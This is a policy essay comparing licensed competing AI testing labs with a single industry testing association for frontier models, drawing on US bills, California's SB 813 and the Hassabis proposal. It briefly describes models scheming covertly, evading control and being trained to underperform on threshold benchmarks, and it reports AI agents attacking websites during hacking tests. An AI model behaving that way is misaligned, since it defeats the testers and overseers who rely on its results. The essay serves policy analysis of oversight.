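# Certifying Frontier AI Testing: Competing Private Testing Labs or a Single Industry-Wide Association

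## What certifying an AI model's tests involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The company that builds it, the developer, usually also runs most of the tests used to judge whether it is safe to release. Governments, researchers and developers now broadly agree that somebody outside the company should check the results. They disagree about whether many testing organisations should compete under one standard or one body should do the testing for the whole industry.

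Other industries have faced versions of this question and split the work into separate jobs: writing a standard, deciding which testers are qualified to apply it, testing the product, issuing a certificate, and acting on that certificate. The last job belongs to someone with power over the product, such as a regulator, court or buyer. Much of the disagreement over AI testing is about which of these jobs one organisation may combine.

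### The chain of roles

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, requires a recognised private testing lab to test and certify certain electrical products before anyone uses them at work. Suppose an electric coffee maker for an office kitchen is one of them.

Certification starts with a written standard that sets out what the product must withstand and how to check it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a coffee pot standard meant to ensure electrical safety. If the standard covers the cord but not the heating element, a dangerous pot can pass every test. The primer also favors standards that describe performance over those that prescribe a design. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe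 must bear, whereas a design standard might require copper of a given gauge and so exclude a steel pipe that would work just as well. In AI policy, the equivalent of a performance standard is an outcome standard, which states how safe the result must be and lets the developer decide how to achieve it.

OSHA leaves the testing of workplace products, such as coffee makers, to private organisations that it recognises as Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories. It holds these labs to two international standards and some policies of its own, and audits them. OSHA says it recognises each lab only for a stated list of test standards. A recognised lab tests the coffee maker, certifies it, and lets the manufacturer apply the lab's own registered mark. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OSHA accepts the certified product for use at work if the lab issued the certificate within its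 recognised scope and from a recognised site. Recognising a lab does not mean that OSHA endorses the equipment the lab certifies.

So one organisation both tests and certifies, while a public agency decides whether that organisation is fit to do so and how much its certificate counts. Certification also relies on other safeguards. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of children's products, for which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission combines outside testing with penalties, market surveillance and recalls. These safeguards fit AI badly, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one after releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

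### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

People use these four words loosely. Carnahan and Phelps define them using the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which jointly publish the relevant standards. Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object by a specified procedure, which produces data but no verdict. An audit is a systematic, independent and documented look at records, statements and other information to see how far somebody has met stated requirements.

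ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO itself doesn't certify anything. Accreditation is a formal finding that a testing lab or certifier is itself competent and impartial. When a government grants accreditation, it is usually called licensing or designation.

ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for testing labs, ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17011 for accreditors. None of these standards specifies how safe a product must be, so a lab could fully comply with ISO/IEC 17025 while running excellent tests against a useless product standard.

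Accreditors, at the top of the chain, attest their own compliance with 17011. Carnahan and Phelps describe peer assessment as one remedy, in which staff from similar bodies evaluate each other. Another is government oversight. According to *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, the validity of most certification systems depends on some level of government oversight.

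Manufacturers can declare conformity themselves instead of seeking certification. Carnahan and Phelps consider such a supplier's declaration suitable where a failure would do little harm, or where there are adequate penalties or ways of removing bad products from the market. A frontier developer that publishes its own safety results is in effect issuing a supplier's declaration, even though the failures people fear from its product would do serious harm.

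### What testers look for in a frontier model

The dangers at issue are help with biological weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and the automation of AI research. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, mentioned all four in a 2025 account of how its members use outside assessors. Its examples show how hard these dangers are to measure reliably.

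A biological test needs to show whether a model could help a user past the steps where would-be weapon makers get stuck, because a model that answers questions about pathogens well may only know microbiology. An outside biologist can check whether the test questions about laboratory protocols correspond to those steps. Cyber tests raise a similar doubt. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden token, and success may show real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles. Cyber tests can also be dangerous. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that AI agents attacked business and government websites that year during tests of their hacking ability. Whether testers can contain the models they test has therefore become a safety question.

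Loss of control covers models that act against instructions or hide what they are doing. The testing organisation Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, another testing organisation, gives models suites of tasks to measure how much AI research they can do unaided. The worry is that a model good at AI research could help build its successors faster than anyone can check them.

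Developers typically first test whether a model crosses a danger threshold. If it does, they test whether safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An outsider can re-run the developer's tests, apply its own methods, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. Re-running helps most when a result falls just short of a threshold. Even then, an exact repeat may be impossible, because a model's answers vary from run to run and the developer may be unwilling to share everything the original test depended on.

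*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the dangers differently, into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Assessing information security takes more than questioning a model, because its answers cannot reveal whether a thief could steal a copy of it.

Certifying a model's tests requires someone to audit its developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level 1 and regard levels 3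 and 4 as not yet feasible. A certificate from a level 1 audit would therefore be useful, but it would not protect against a developer determined to mislead.

Fathom, an organisation that advocates competing private testers, puts more emphasis on testing the models themselves. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it wants outside bodies to examine models with their own tools, in what it calls an independent crash-test, and not merely to confirm that developers do what they claim, so that good procedures alone don't earn a pass. That seems right but incomplete, because a crash test would miss a careless security team. Brundage and colleagues' audits would also include tests of the models anyway.

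Existing certification has the same split. Certifiers of products follow ISO/IEC 17065, while certifiers of management systems (the way an organisation runs its work) follow ISO/IEC 17021. The Schwartz Reisman Institute warned that people often mistake a management-system certificate for a product certificate, and recommended rules for AI that would combine the two. Certifiers still sell the two separately. In October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the British Standards Institution, which already certified whole organisations, added performance tests for chatbots and similar applications, and an assessment of risk management for individual products. These schemes cover AI products in general, so a frontier developer could pass every one of them without anyone having tested whether its model would help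 someone build a bioweapon.

### The two designs

With competing testing labs, a public authority sets the standard and licenses several private labs to test against it. The developer picks a lab, which examines the model and issues the certificate. The authority is meant to stop labs from competing for business by being lenient. In Fathom's version, the builder, tester and standard-setter are three separate entities, and developers opt in because passing gives them a trusted signal and some legal clarity. US bills and laws call the licensed labs independent verification organizations (IVOs).

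A single testing association would write the test standards for the whole industry, run the tests or control whoever runs them, and decide who passes. Every developer would then face the same standards, and none could look for a more lenient tester. The association might be a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a government agency. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modeled on the financial industry's SRO (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

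In their pure forms the designs hand out the roles like this:

| Role | Office coffee maker | Competing testing labs | Single testing association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | A standards organisation | A public authority | The association |
| Accredits the testers | OSHA | A public authority, by licence | No separate accreditor; a government agency may supervise the association |
| Tests | A recognised private lab | The licensed lab the developer picks | The association or its contractors |
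| Issues the certificate | The same lab | The same lab | The association |
| Acts on the certificate | OSHA and the employer | Regulators, courts, buyers | The association, its supervising agency, buyers |

Proposals for the last row vary widely. Fathom's comparison of plans from 2026 includes one that would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a deployment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would go further and let government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI's plan would give government only an advisory role. The consequences of a failed test matter at least as much as the choice of tester, because it makes little difference who ran the test if nobody has to act on the result.

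### How the debate arose

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024) was an early case for outside testing made by a developer. It described the company's own safety testing as insufficient because it rested on the decisions of a single private actor. Anthropic expected a "diverse ecosystem" of testers to take over. Private firms would test models as accountants audit books, universities would run testing programmes, and governments would handle a small number of tests, chiefly those touching national security. The paper also outlined a two-stage procedure, with a fast automated screen set to miss as little as possible, then slower expert-led testing wherever the screen found a potential problem. It did not claim to know what structure would work, and asked for experiments.

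In the same 2024 essay, Anthropic warned that industry-led consortia might favour compliance rules that only large companies can afford. By September 2026 it was in talks with Google and OpenAI about an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment, according to CNN reporting that Rubio-Licht relays. Anthropic's earlier objection applies to this idea with some force, though talks are not a commitment and a body under public supervision could avoid the problem.

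Institutions for certifying AI tests developed more slowly than the arguments about them. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said that few organisations could yet do rigorous and secure assessments and that accreditation was at an early stage. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called for an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. By early October California's governor had signed two laws on AI evaluators, and nearly 30 countries had backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

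### Credibility, capture and competition

The two designs can be compared by how credible their certificates would be. A certificate is credible if someone who trusts neither the developer nor the tester still has good reason to believe it. That requires skill, access to the model, independence, and tests that measure the right thing, which Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes as "notoriously difficult" to build. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's unit for AI testing and standards, which found safety issues that developers then addressed. Both are government bodies, so their record is only indirect evidence about private labs or an industry association.

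An overseer is captured when it serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. A testing lab might be captured because developers pay it, and an association might be captured because developers run it. Capture could lead to more than a few lenient verdicts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. This could happen, for instance, if a certificate gave a careless developer a defence in court.

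Competition matters both among AI developers and among the labs that test their models. Certification could cost so much that only the largest developers can afford it. Anthropic raised this concern in 2024 about tests that are accurate but hard to administer. Competition among labs might improve methods and lower prices, or it might reward evaluator shopping, in which a developer chooses whichever tester is likely to require the least or judge most leniently. A single association would end evaluator shopping, but it would have no rival to expose its mistakes.

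## How a market of licensed private testing labs works

The design with several testing labs grew out of the idea of a regulatory market, in which the government sets the results an industry must achieve, licenses private regulators, and requires each firm to buy oversight from one of them. Gillian Hadfield, now of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, now of Anthropic, proposed this for AI in December 2019. The US bills on IVOs follow the same outline, but several omit a part that the rest depends on.

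### Regulatory markets and private governance

Hadfield and Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that ordinary regulation of AI has two problems. Legislatures and agencies are slow to turn broad aims into technical requirements, and if they leave the details to industry standards bodies, private experts end up making choices that ought to belong to the public. Not every technical standard has the second problem. The Franklin Institute, a private body, set safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836, but the goal of preventing explosions did not need a democratic decision. An ISO report on bias in AI does raise the problem, because it offers statistical measures for a harm that judges, juries and regulators otherwise assess through legal concepts such as disparate impact.

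Catastrophic AI risk is partly like boiler safety, because everyone agrees on some of what must be prevented, such as a model helping to make a bioweapon. But how much of that risk to accept in return for benefits like faster medical research is a political question, and a testing lab has no special authority to answer it.

A regulatory market leaves that question with government and gives the technical work to private regulators. Unlike a testing lab, these regulators could write requirements for their clients, monitor them and penalise them. The IVOs in US bills have a narrower job, which is to examine a developer, report what they find and recommend changes.

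Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also proposes competing private bodies but makes their oversight voluntary. Government would authorise the bodies, which would check whether participating developers meet a "heightened standard of care". In exchange, those developers would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for injury or damage) when customers misuse their models. Ball would have these bodies oversee the whole firm, because developers now update models almost weekly and a rule tied to one model soon goes out of date. He was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored a California bill based on a similar exchange.

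When participation is mandatory, the main danger is that developers will find a lenient tester. Making it voluntary limits how demanding the standard can be, because developers will stay out if meeting it costs more than the legal protection is worth. A developer that doesn't fear lawsuits has little reason to join at all.

### From the public standard to the revoked licence

The most detailed legal text for such a market is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Its provisions show how each step would work and where it could fail.

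Congress would set the outcome standard, which requires a developer's safeguards to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve, for example, a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades control. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for the frameworks in which developers describe how they manage such risks.

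Nobody can measure whether a developer has met this standard. In Hadfield and Clark's example, a regulator can count how many fraudulent transactions a bank's system approves, but no one can similarly count the disasters that a model might have caused. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard, the tester also weighs benefits against possible deaths, the kind of choice Hadfield and Clark wanted to keep in public hands.

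A numerical standard would be easier to apply. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A lab could check this in an afternoon, but a model that answers one forbidden question in twenty would still pass. That rate may be tolerable for offensive jokes, but it is clearly too high for instructions to grow a pathogen.

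Next, the Under Secretary would license the testers. An applicant submits a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, its procedure for prescribing fixes, how it will keep up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on the decision.

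An official who understands less than the applicants do would in practice approve whatever they propose. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". In California, groups also questioned whether the Attorney General's office had the staff or technical knowledge to judge applicants' plans. Every later step depends on the licence, so licensing seems to merit more money and attention than the bill gives it.

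Under the bill, each "very large" developer would have to hire a licensed lab, or IVO. A developer is very large if its revenue over the previous three years exceeded $5 billion and its spending on AI reached at least $10 billion. The developer would choose and pay the lab, which makes evaluator shopping possible. The requirement would take effect only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with the capacity to do the work, so it would never take effect if no qualified lab applied. The head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

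The lab then examines the developer at least every six months, or more often if it thinks the risks require it. It can demand unredacted documents, interviews with staff, and access to systems. Its work also covers models that the developer uses only internally. The developer may impose narrow security rules, but the lab's report must disclose any serious limit on access so that readers can see what the lab could not check.

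The FRONTIER Act defines an assessment as a review of whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The bill leaves the amount and type of hands-on testing to the lab's approved plan and the Under Secretary's regulations. A lab could hardly judge safeguards well without attacking them, but if the plan and regulations are weak, it could satisfy the law mostly by reading documents.

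The lab issues a signed report rather than a simple pass certificate. It sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot revise it first. The developer has 14 days to tell the lab how it will respond to any recommended fixes, and the lab then has seven days to state whether that response is adequate. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the report. If new information overturns a favorable finding, the lab must issue a supplementary report within seven days.

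If the lab concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Violating an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per day. A public official therefore decides whether to stop the model, and a court can review that decision.

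That leaves a gap when safeguards are inadequate but danger is not imminent. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per day for developers that fail to hire an IVO, deny it access or skip the required replies, but not for those that refuse a recommended fix. The Under Secretary could close the gap, because the bill calls for regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Until then, a developer could reply on time to a highly critical report and continue without making the recommended fixes.

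Finally, the Under Secretary must revoke a lab's licence on certain findings, for example that the lab submitted a misleading plan, lost its independence, uses obsolete methods, or failed to follow its plan in a way that materially impairs its work. A lab also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the lab had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

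An official might hesitate to revoke a lab's license in a market with only two or three qualified labs, because removing one could leave developers with nobody to test their models. Revocation could also come too late, since the worst evidence of a lab's carelessness might be a disaster. The bill best addresses these problems by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, including one meant to reproduce earlier findings. The Under Secretary could have a rival lab repeat the work and learn something about both labs without waiting for an accident.

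### Why competition is meant to improve the tests

Hadfield and Clark expect competing regulators to invest in "regulatory technology". A private regulator of banks might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems perform. They doubt that public agencies would build such tools. AI developers already do similar work when their "red teams" attack a model to find ways around its safeguards. A regulatory market would move part of that work to independent firms, which would have to satisfy the government to keep their licences and developers to earn their fees.

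Supporters of the FRONTIER Act also argue that fixing a testing method in law would keep it in force long after models had made it obsolete. Fathom praises the bill for licensing competing organisations that can improve their methods, and King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, likes that it avoids writing detailed technical standards into statute. This is a good reason to leave methods open, but a weaker reason to expect that competition will favour the better method.

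The whole argument depends on a condition in Clark and Hadfield's early version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Each private regulator must show that its approach achieves the outcomes government requires before it gets a licence, and must keep showing this to retain it. Regulators then compete to reach the required level of safety most cheaply or with the least disruption, rather than on how well they achieve public goals.

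Suppose one lab spends six weeks attacking a model's safeguards and a rival spends one. If the shorter test finds the same problems, the rival deserves the business, and other labs will copy its methods. If it misses dangerous problems and government can tell, the rival loses its licence. But if government can't tell, the rival still wins clients because it is faster and cheaper, and competition rewards the worse test. A developer choosing a lab can't distinguish a shorter test that finds the same problems from one that misses them.

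For catastrophic risks, government needs a way to measure a lab's quality other than counting catastrophes. It could plant known flaws in a model and see which labs find them, or compare the results of two labs that test the same model independently. Neither method would prove that a lab can find an unknown danger, but repeated failure would be a good reason to revoke its licence.

The market must also have enough clients to support the labs. The small number of frontier developers is a serious drawback for labs that sell to them, though Ball counts it as an advantage because it makes the developers easier to keep track of under the law. A lab with four clients might not survive losing one, and every client would know it. The labs would depend on fees from the same few developers that shop for leniency.

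Competition could also discourage labs from sharing what they learn. A lab that discovers a new way to break a model's safeguards has a commercial reason to keep it private, even though the public would be safer if every lab used it in testing. Licensing rules can require some disclosure. Ball suggests that a private governance body could pass safety information between developers, who might breach antitrust law by exchanging it directly.

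Hadfield and Clark see another possible benefit in labs that work across borders. A lab could hold licences from several governments and tailor its work to each one's requirements. If the governments trusted one another's licensing, they could also agree to accept each other's test results, which would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every country.

### How the laws and proposals differ

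California's SB 813 became law in a form that shares little with its early version beyond the idea of approved private testers. Under the March 2025 version, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Attorney General would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify developers or their models against plans the organisations had written themselves. The Attorney General could not have changed those plans and would have had to designate at least one organisation. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to be designated and thought only a handful of bodies had the necessary expertise.

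The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the June 2026 version of the bill, which centred instead on a seven-member state commission. The commission would publish two kinds of standard, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, whereas established standards organisations draw on thousands of experts. The final law does not include the commission.

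Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law on 9 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, criteria for designating IVOs, and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge a developer reasonable market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result.

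The signed law therefore creates the licensing step but sets no outcome standard for how safe a model must be. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards. Buyers will be able to tell from a tester's designation that the state considers it competent, but not what its approval of a particular model means.

Legislators had a political reason to start with the testers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several earlier bills that lost their auditing requirements or failed. Business groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with neither common standards nor enough resources. Legislators find it hard to require audits when there are no auditors, but few people become auditors until audits are required. SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, are meant to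 address the shortage of auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that this was a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

Other states have taken smaller steps. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a formal study of the IVO model, according to Fathom. The following month Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs. Under the pilot, the state sets the safety outcomes and independent experts check whether products meet them, a step that California's law lacks.

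At the federal level, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license and oversee independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large frontier developers would have to retain an IVO. According to the lawmakers' summary, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the IVO would verify that the developer follows its own safety framework and check that the framework is adequate. The adequacy check matters more because a developer with a weak framework can pass the compliance check just by following it.

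The FRONTIER Act turns one part of that draft into bill text, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports, but separates compliance audits from assessments of safeguards. Large developers need an annual compliance audit from a competent third party with no financial interest in them, but the auditor doesn't need an IVO licence. Only very large developers need a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order that the developer can then challenge, whereas the draft would have attorneys general seek a court injunction.

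The bill covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could escape the law. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in this area. SB 813 would probably survive because it imposes none, but a future California law making SB 813's audits compulsory probably would not.

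The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, June 2026) sets a lower threshold. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would have to engage a qualified outside evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would examine the models and safeguards, then publish a review of the developer's risk report, stating any disagreements. Licensing is one possible way to decide which evaluators are qualified.

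| Version | Who licenses testers | What testers do | Must developers take part? | Effect of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | California's Attorney General | Certify heightened care and best practice | No | A defence against injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, as signed | California's Government Operations Agency | Assess the risks of AI systems and models | No | Relevant but not conclusive evidence in court |
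| Connecticut's pilot | The state | Check products against outcomes that the state sets | No | A signal to the market |
| Virginia's study | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | No | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI's director | Check compliance and adequacy twice a year | Large frontier developers must | Attorneys general can seek penalties or an injunction |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Judge adequacy at least every six months | Very large frontier developers must | The Commerce Secretary can act on imminent catastrophic risk |
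| Anthropic's framework | Possibly a government agency | Examine models and publish a review | Covered developers must | Options include fines and blocked deployment, with no protection from lawsuits |

Anthropic offers several options for blocking a dangerous model. A government agency could act if the developer had not completed required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the evaluator or the developer's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Because "significant" risk is enough, the agency could act in some of the cases that fall into the FRONTIER Act's gap between inadequate and imminent.

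The same framework includes possible limits on the agency's power. One would require it to go to court for any remedy. Another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk and let it act only on the listed violations. The second limit guards against political interference, but it makes the choice of evaluator critical. If the agency saw a serious danger that a developer's evaluator did not, it could intervene only by showing that the evaluator was unfit or lacked time or access. Anthropic is proposing rules that would apply to itself, and a limit like this would benefit a developer whatever the motive for proposing it.

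### Should certification protect anyone from lawsuits?

Developers need a reason to join a voluntary system, and legal protection is the strongest one available. Ball would limit the protection to tort claims over customers' misuse, so civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply. In return, developers would accept closer scrutiny than the law now requires. The protection could be valuable to them because, without it, a developer that meets all of a strict tester's requirements may still face years of litigation over what a criminal did with its model, even if it eventually wins.

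The March 2025 version of SB 813 went much further than Ball. It would have given a defence to anyone sued over injury or property damage caused by a certified model, unless they had acted intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The committee added that such a company would have an incentive not to investigate problems, since knowing about them might make its conduct look intentional.

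The strongest argument against immunity came from the Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group. Courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so a developer that met a certifier's sound standards has a strong defence without any new law. Immunity makes the most difference when the standards are poor, which is when injured people most need to be able to sue. The argument leaves out the cost to a developer of winning a case, but that cost hardly justifies immunity for negligence.

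Immunity would also make competition between testers more dangerous. If every certificate gives the same protection, developers have the most reason to seek the one that is easiest to obtain. The committee warned of a race to the bottom and noted that a careless certifier would face no penalty beyond losing its designation.

California weakened its proposed legal protection for certified developers in stages. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care until someone produced evidence to the contrary. The signed law drops the presumption and makes an audit that follows an identified standard relevant evidence in a lawsuit, though the audit does not decide the case. Anthropic opposes immunity, safe harbours and presumptions for developers that comply with a federal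 regime. Its view carries some extra weight because, as a developer, it would stand to gain from such protection.

The federal proposals would protect the testers instead. IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that the Great American AI Act draft already included a liability shield for IVOs. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had acted consistently with its legal obligations could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

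This shield is easier to justify. A small testing lab could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, might not find an insurer, and might never enter the market without protection. The developer, which built the model and profits from it, could still face ordinary lawsuits. But near-total immunity removes one of the few pressures on a lab to be careful and leaves licensing as almost the only check on careless testing. A cap on damages, or an exception for gross negligence, would keep some of that pressure without bankrupting a lab for an honest mistake.

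### The precedent of electrical testing

OSHA's rules for workplace equipment once named particular testing labs, including Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation that both wrote safety standards and tested products against them. In 1988 OSHA opened testing to any lab that could gain its recognition. A manufacturer could then take the same product to a different recognised lab, whose certificate would be equally valid.

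The change ended the named labs' legal privilege, but new labs still could not decide for themselves what counted as safe. Labs can compete on price, speed and service while testing against the same requirements. This is close to what Clark and Hadfield had in mind, and it shows that a public agency can run such a system while private labs do the testing.

The opening of the market is evidence about access to it, but not about the quality of the labs' work or whether competition made electrical products safer. Testing the effect on safety would require comparing rates of injury or defects before and after 1988, and separating the effect of the new labs from changes in standards, products and workplaces.

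The comparison with AI also makes the case for private labs look stronger than it is. A second lab can repeat an electrical test on an identical coffee maker and expect much the same result, so a careless certificate is fairly easy to expose. Repeating a test of an AI model reveals much less about whether the first lab did its work properly. OSHA also opened its market when labs already had written test standards to share, whereas California is preparing to designate testers before anyone has settled what their tests must show.

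## How a single industry-wide testing association works

A single testing association is meant to prevent a problem with licensed testing labs, which is that two developers could hire different labs and get different verdicts on equally dangerous models. Demis Hassabis made the best-known proposal for such an association in July 2026. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

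Hassabis modeled his proposal on an industry association in finance, and the US nuclear industry has another that could serve as a model. Both associations operate alongside a public regulator, but the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning by late 2026 would not.

### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asks the US to set up a "Standards Body", either as a public-private partnership under federal oversight or as a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. AI companies would probably provide most of the funding, which would have to cover first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing.

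The association would first decide which models to test by choosing benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and setting a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights are public. Models below it, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

Benchmarks could catch a dangerous model trained with too little computation to reach the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. But a model would have to be run on the benchmarks before anyone could tell whether it needed further testing, and a developer could train it to do badly on them. Even without cheating, a model that answered questions about viruses well but did poorly on most other subjects might fall below a benchmark threshold.

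A moving threshold poses a more serious problem. Hassabis would update the benchmarks to keep pace with AI's progress. If the threshold rises with the best models, a model that was frontier-class two years ago becomes exempt, though it is as dangerous as before. Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that today's cyber capabilities, and graver biological and nuclear threats, could be in open-source models within 18 months. Those models may well trail the frontier by then, so the body would need a second threshold, fixed to a level of danger, to be sure of testing them.

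Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, in Hassabis's words "up to 30 days before release". This makes 30 days the maximum, so a developer that submitted its model four days before launch would still be taking part. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule. After release, developers would work with the body to fix any critical weaknesses discovered.

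Even testing a model a month before release may be too late. The UK AI Security Institute warned in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Hassabis would encourage developers to keep strong internal security and vet key staff, but his formal test is tied to release. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly examinations, which also cover models in internal use, are better suited to catching these early risks.

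The association would write and run tests for national security risks together with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, the government research centres whose staff include the country's nuclear weapons designers. This is sensible because a realistic test of whether a model could help build a weapon may depend on secrets that no private organisation should hold. Other tests would look for deception or for attempts by a model to get around its safeguards. The association would also check practices such as watermarking AI-made images and keeping a model's written reasoning readable to people.

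Hassabis suggests revising the tests about once a quarter at first and dropping any that have become too easy. Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write "held-out" tests and keep them from developers, because a model trained on the questions, even by accident, can score well without becoming any safer or more capable. But a developer that fails a secret test cannot check whether it was fair, and outside scientists cannot check whether it measures anything. Secrecy is tolerable when a test is voluntary but much harder to defend when failure keeps a product off the market. Since the body would be retiring tests every few months, it could publish the retired ones, except any that would teach someone to do harm.

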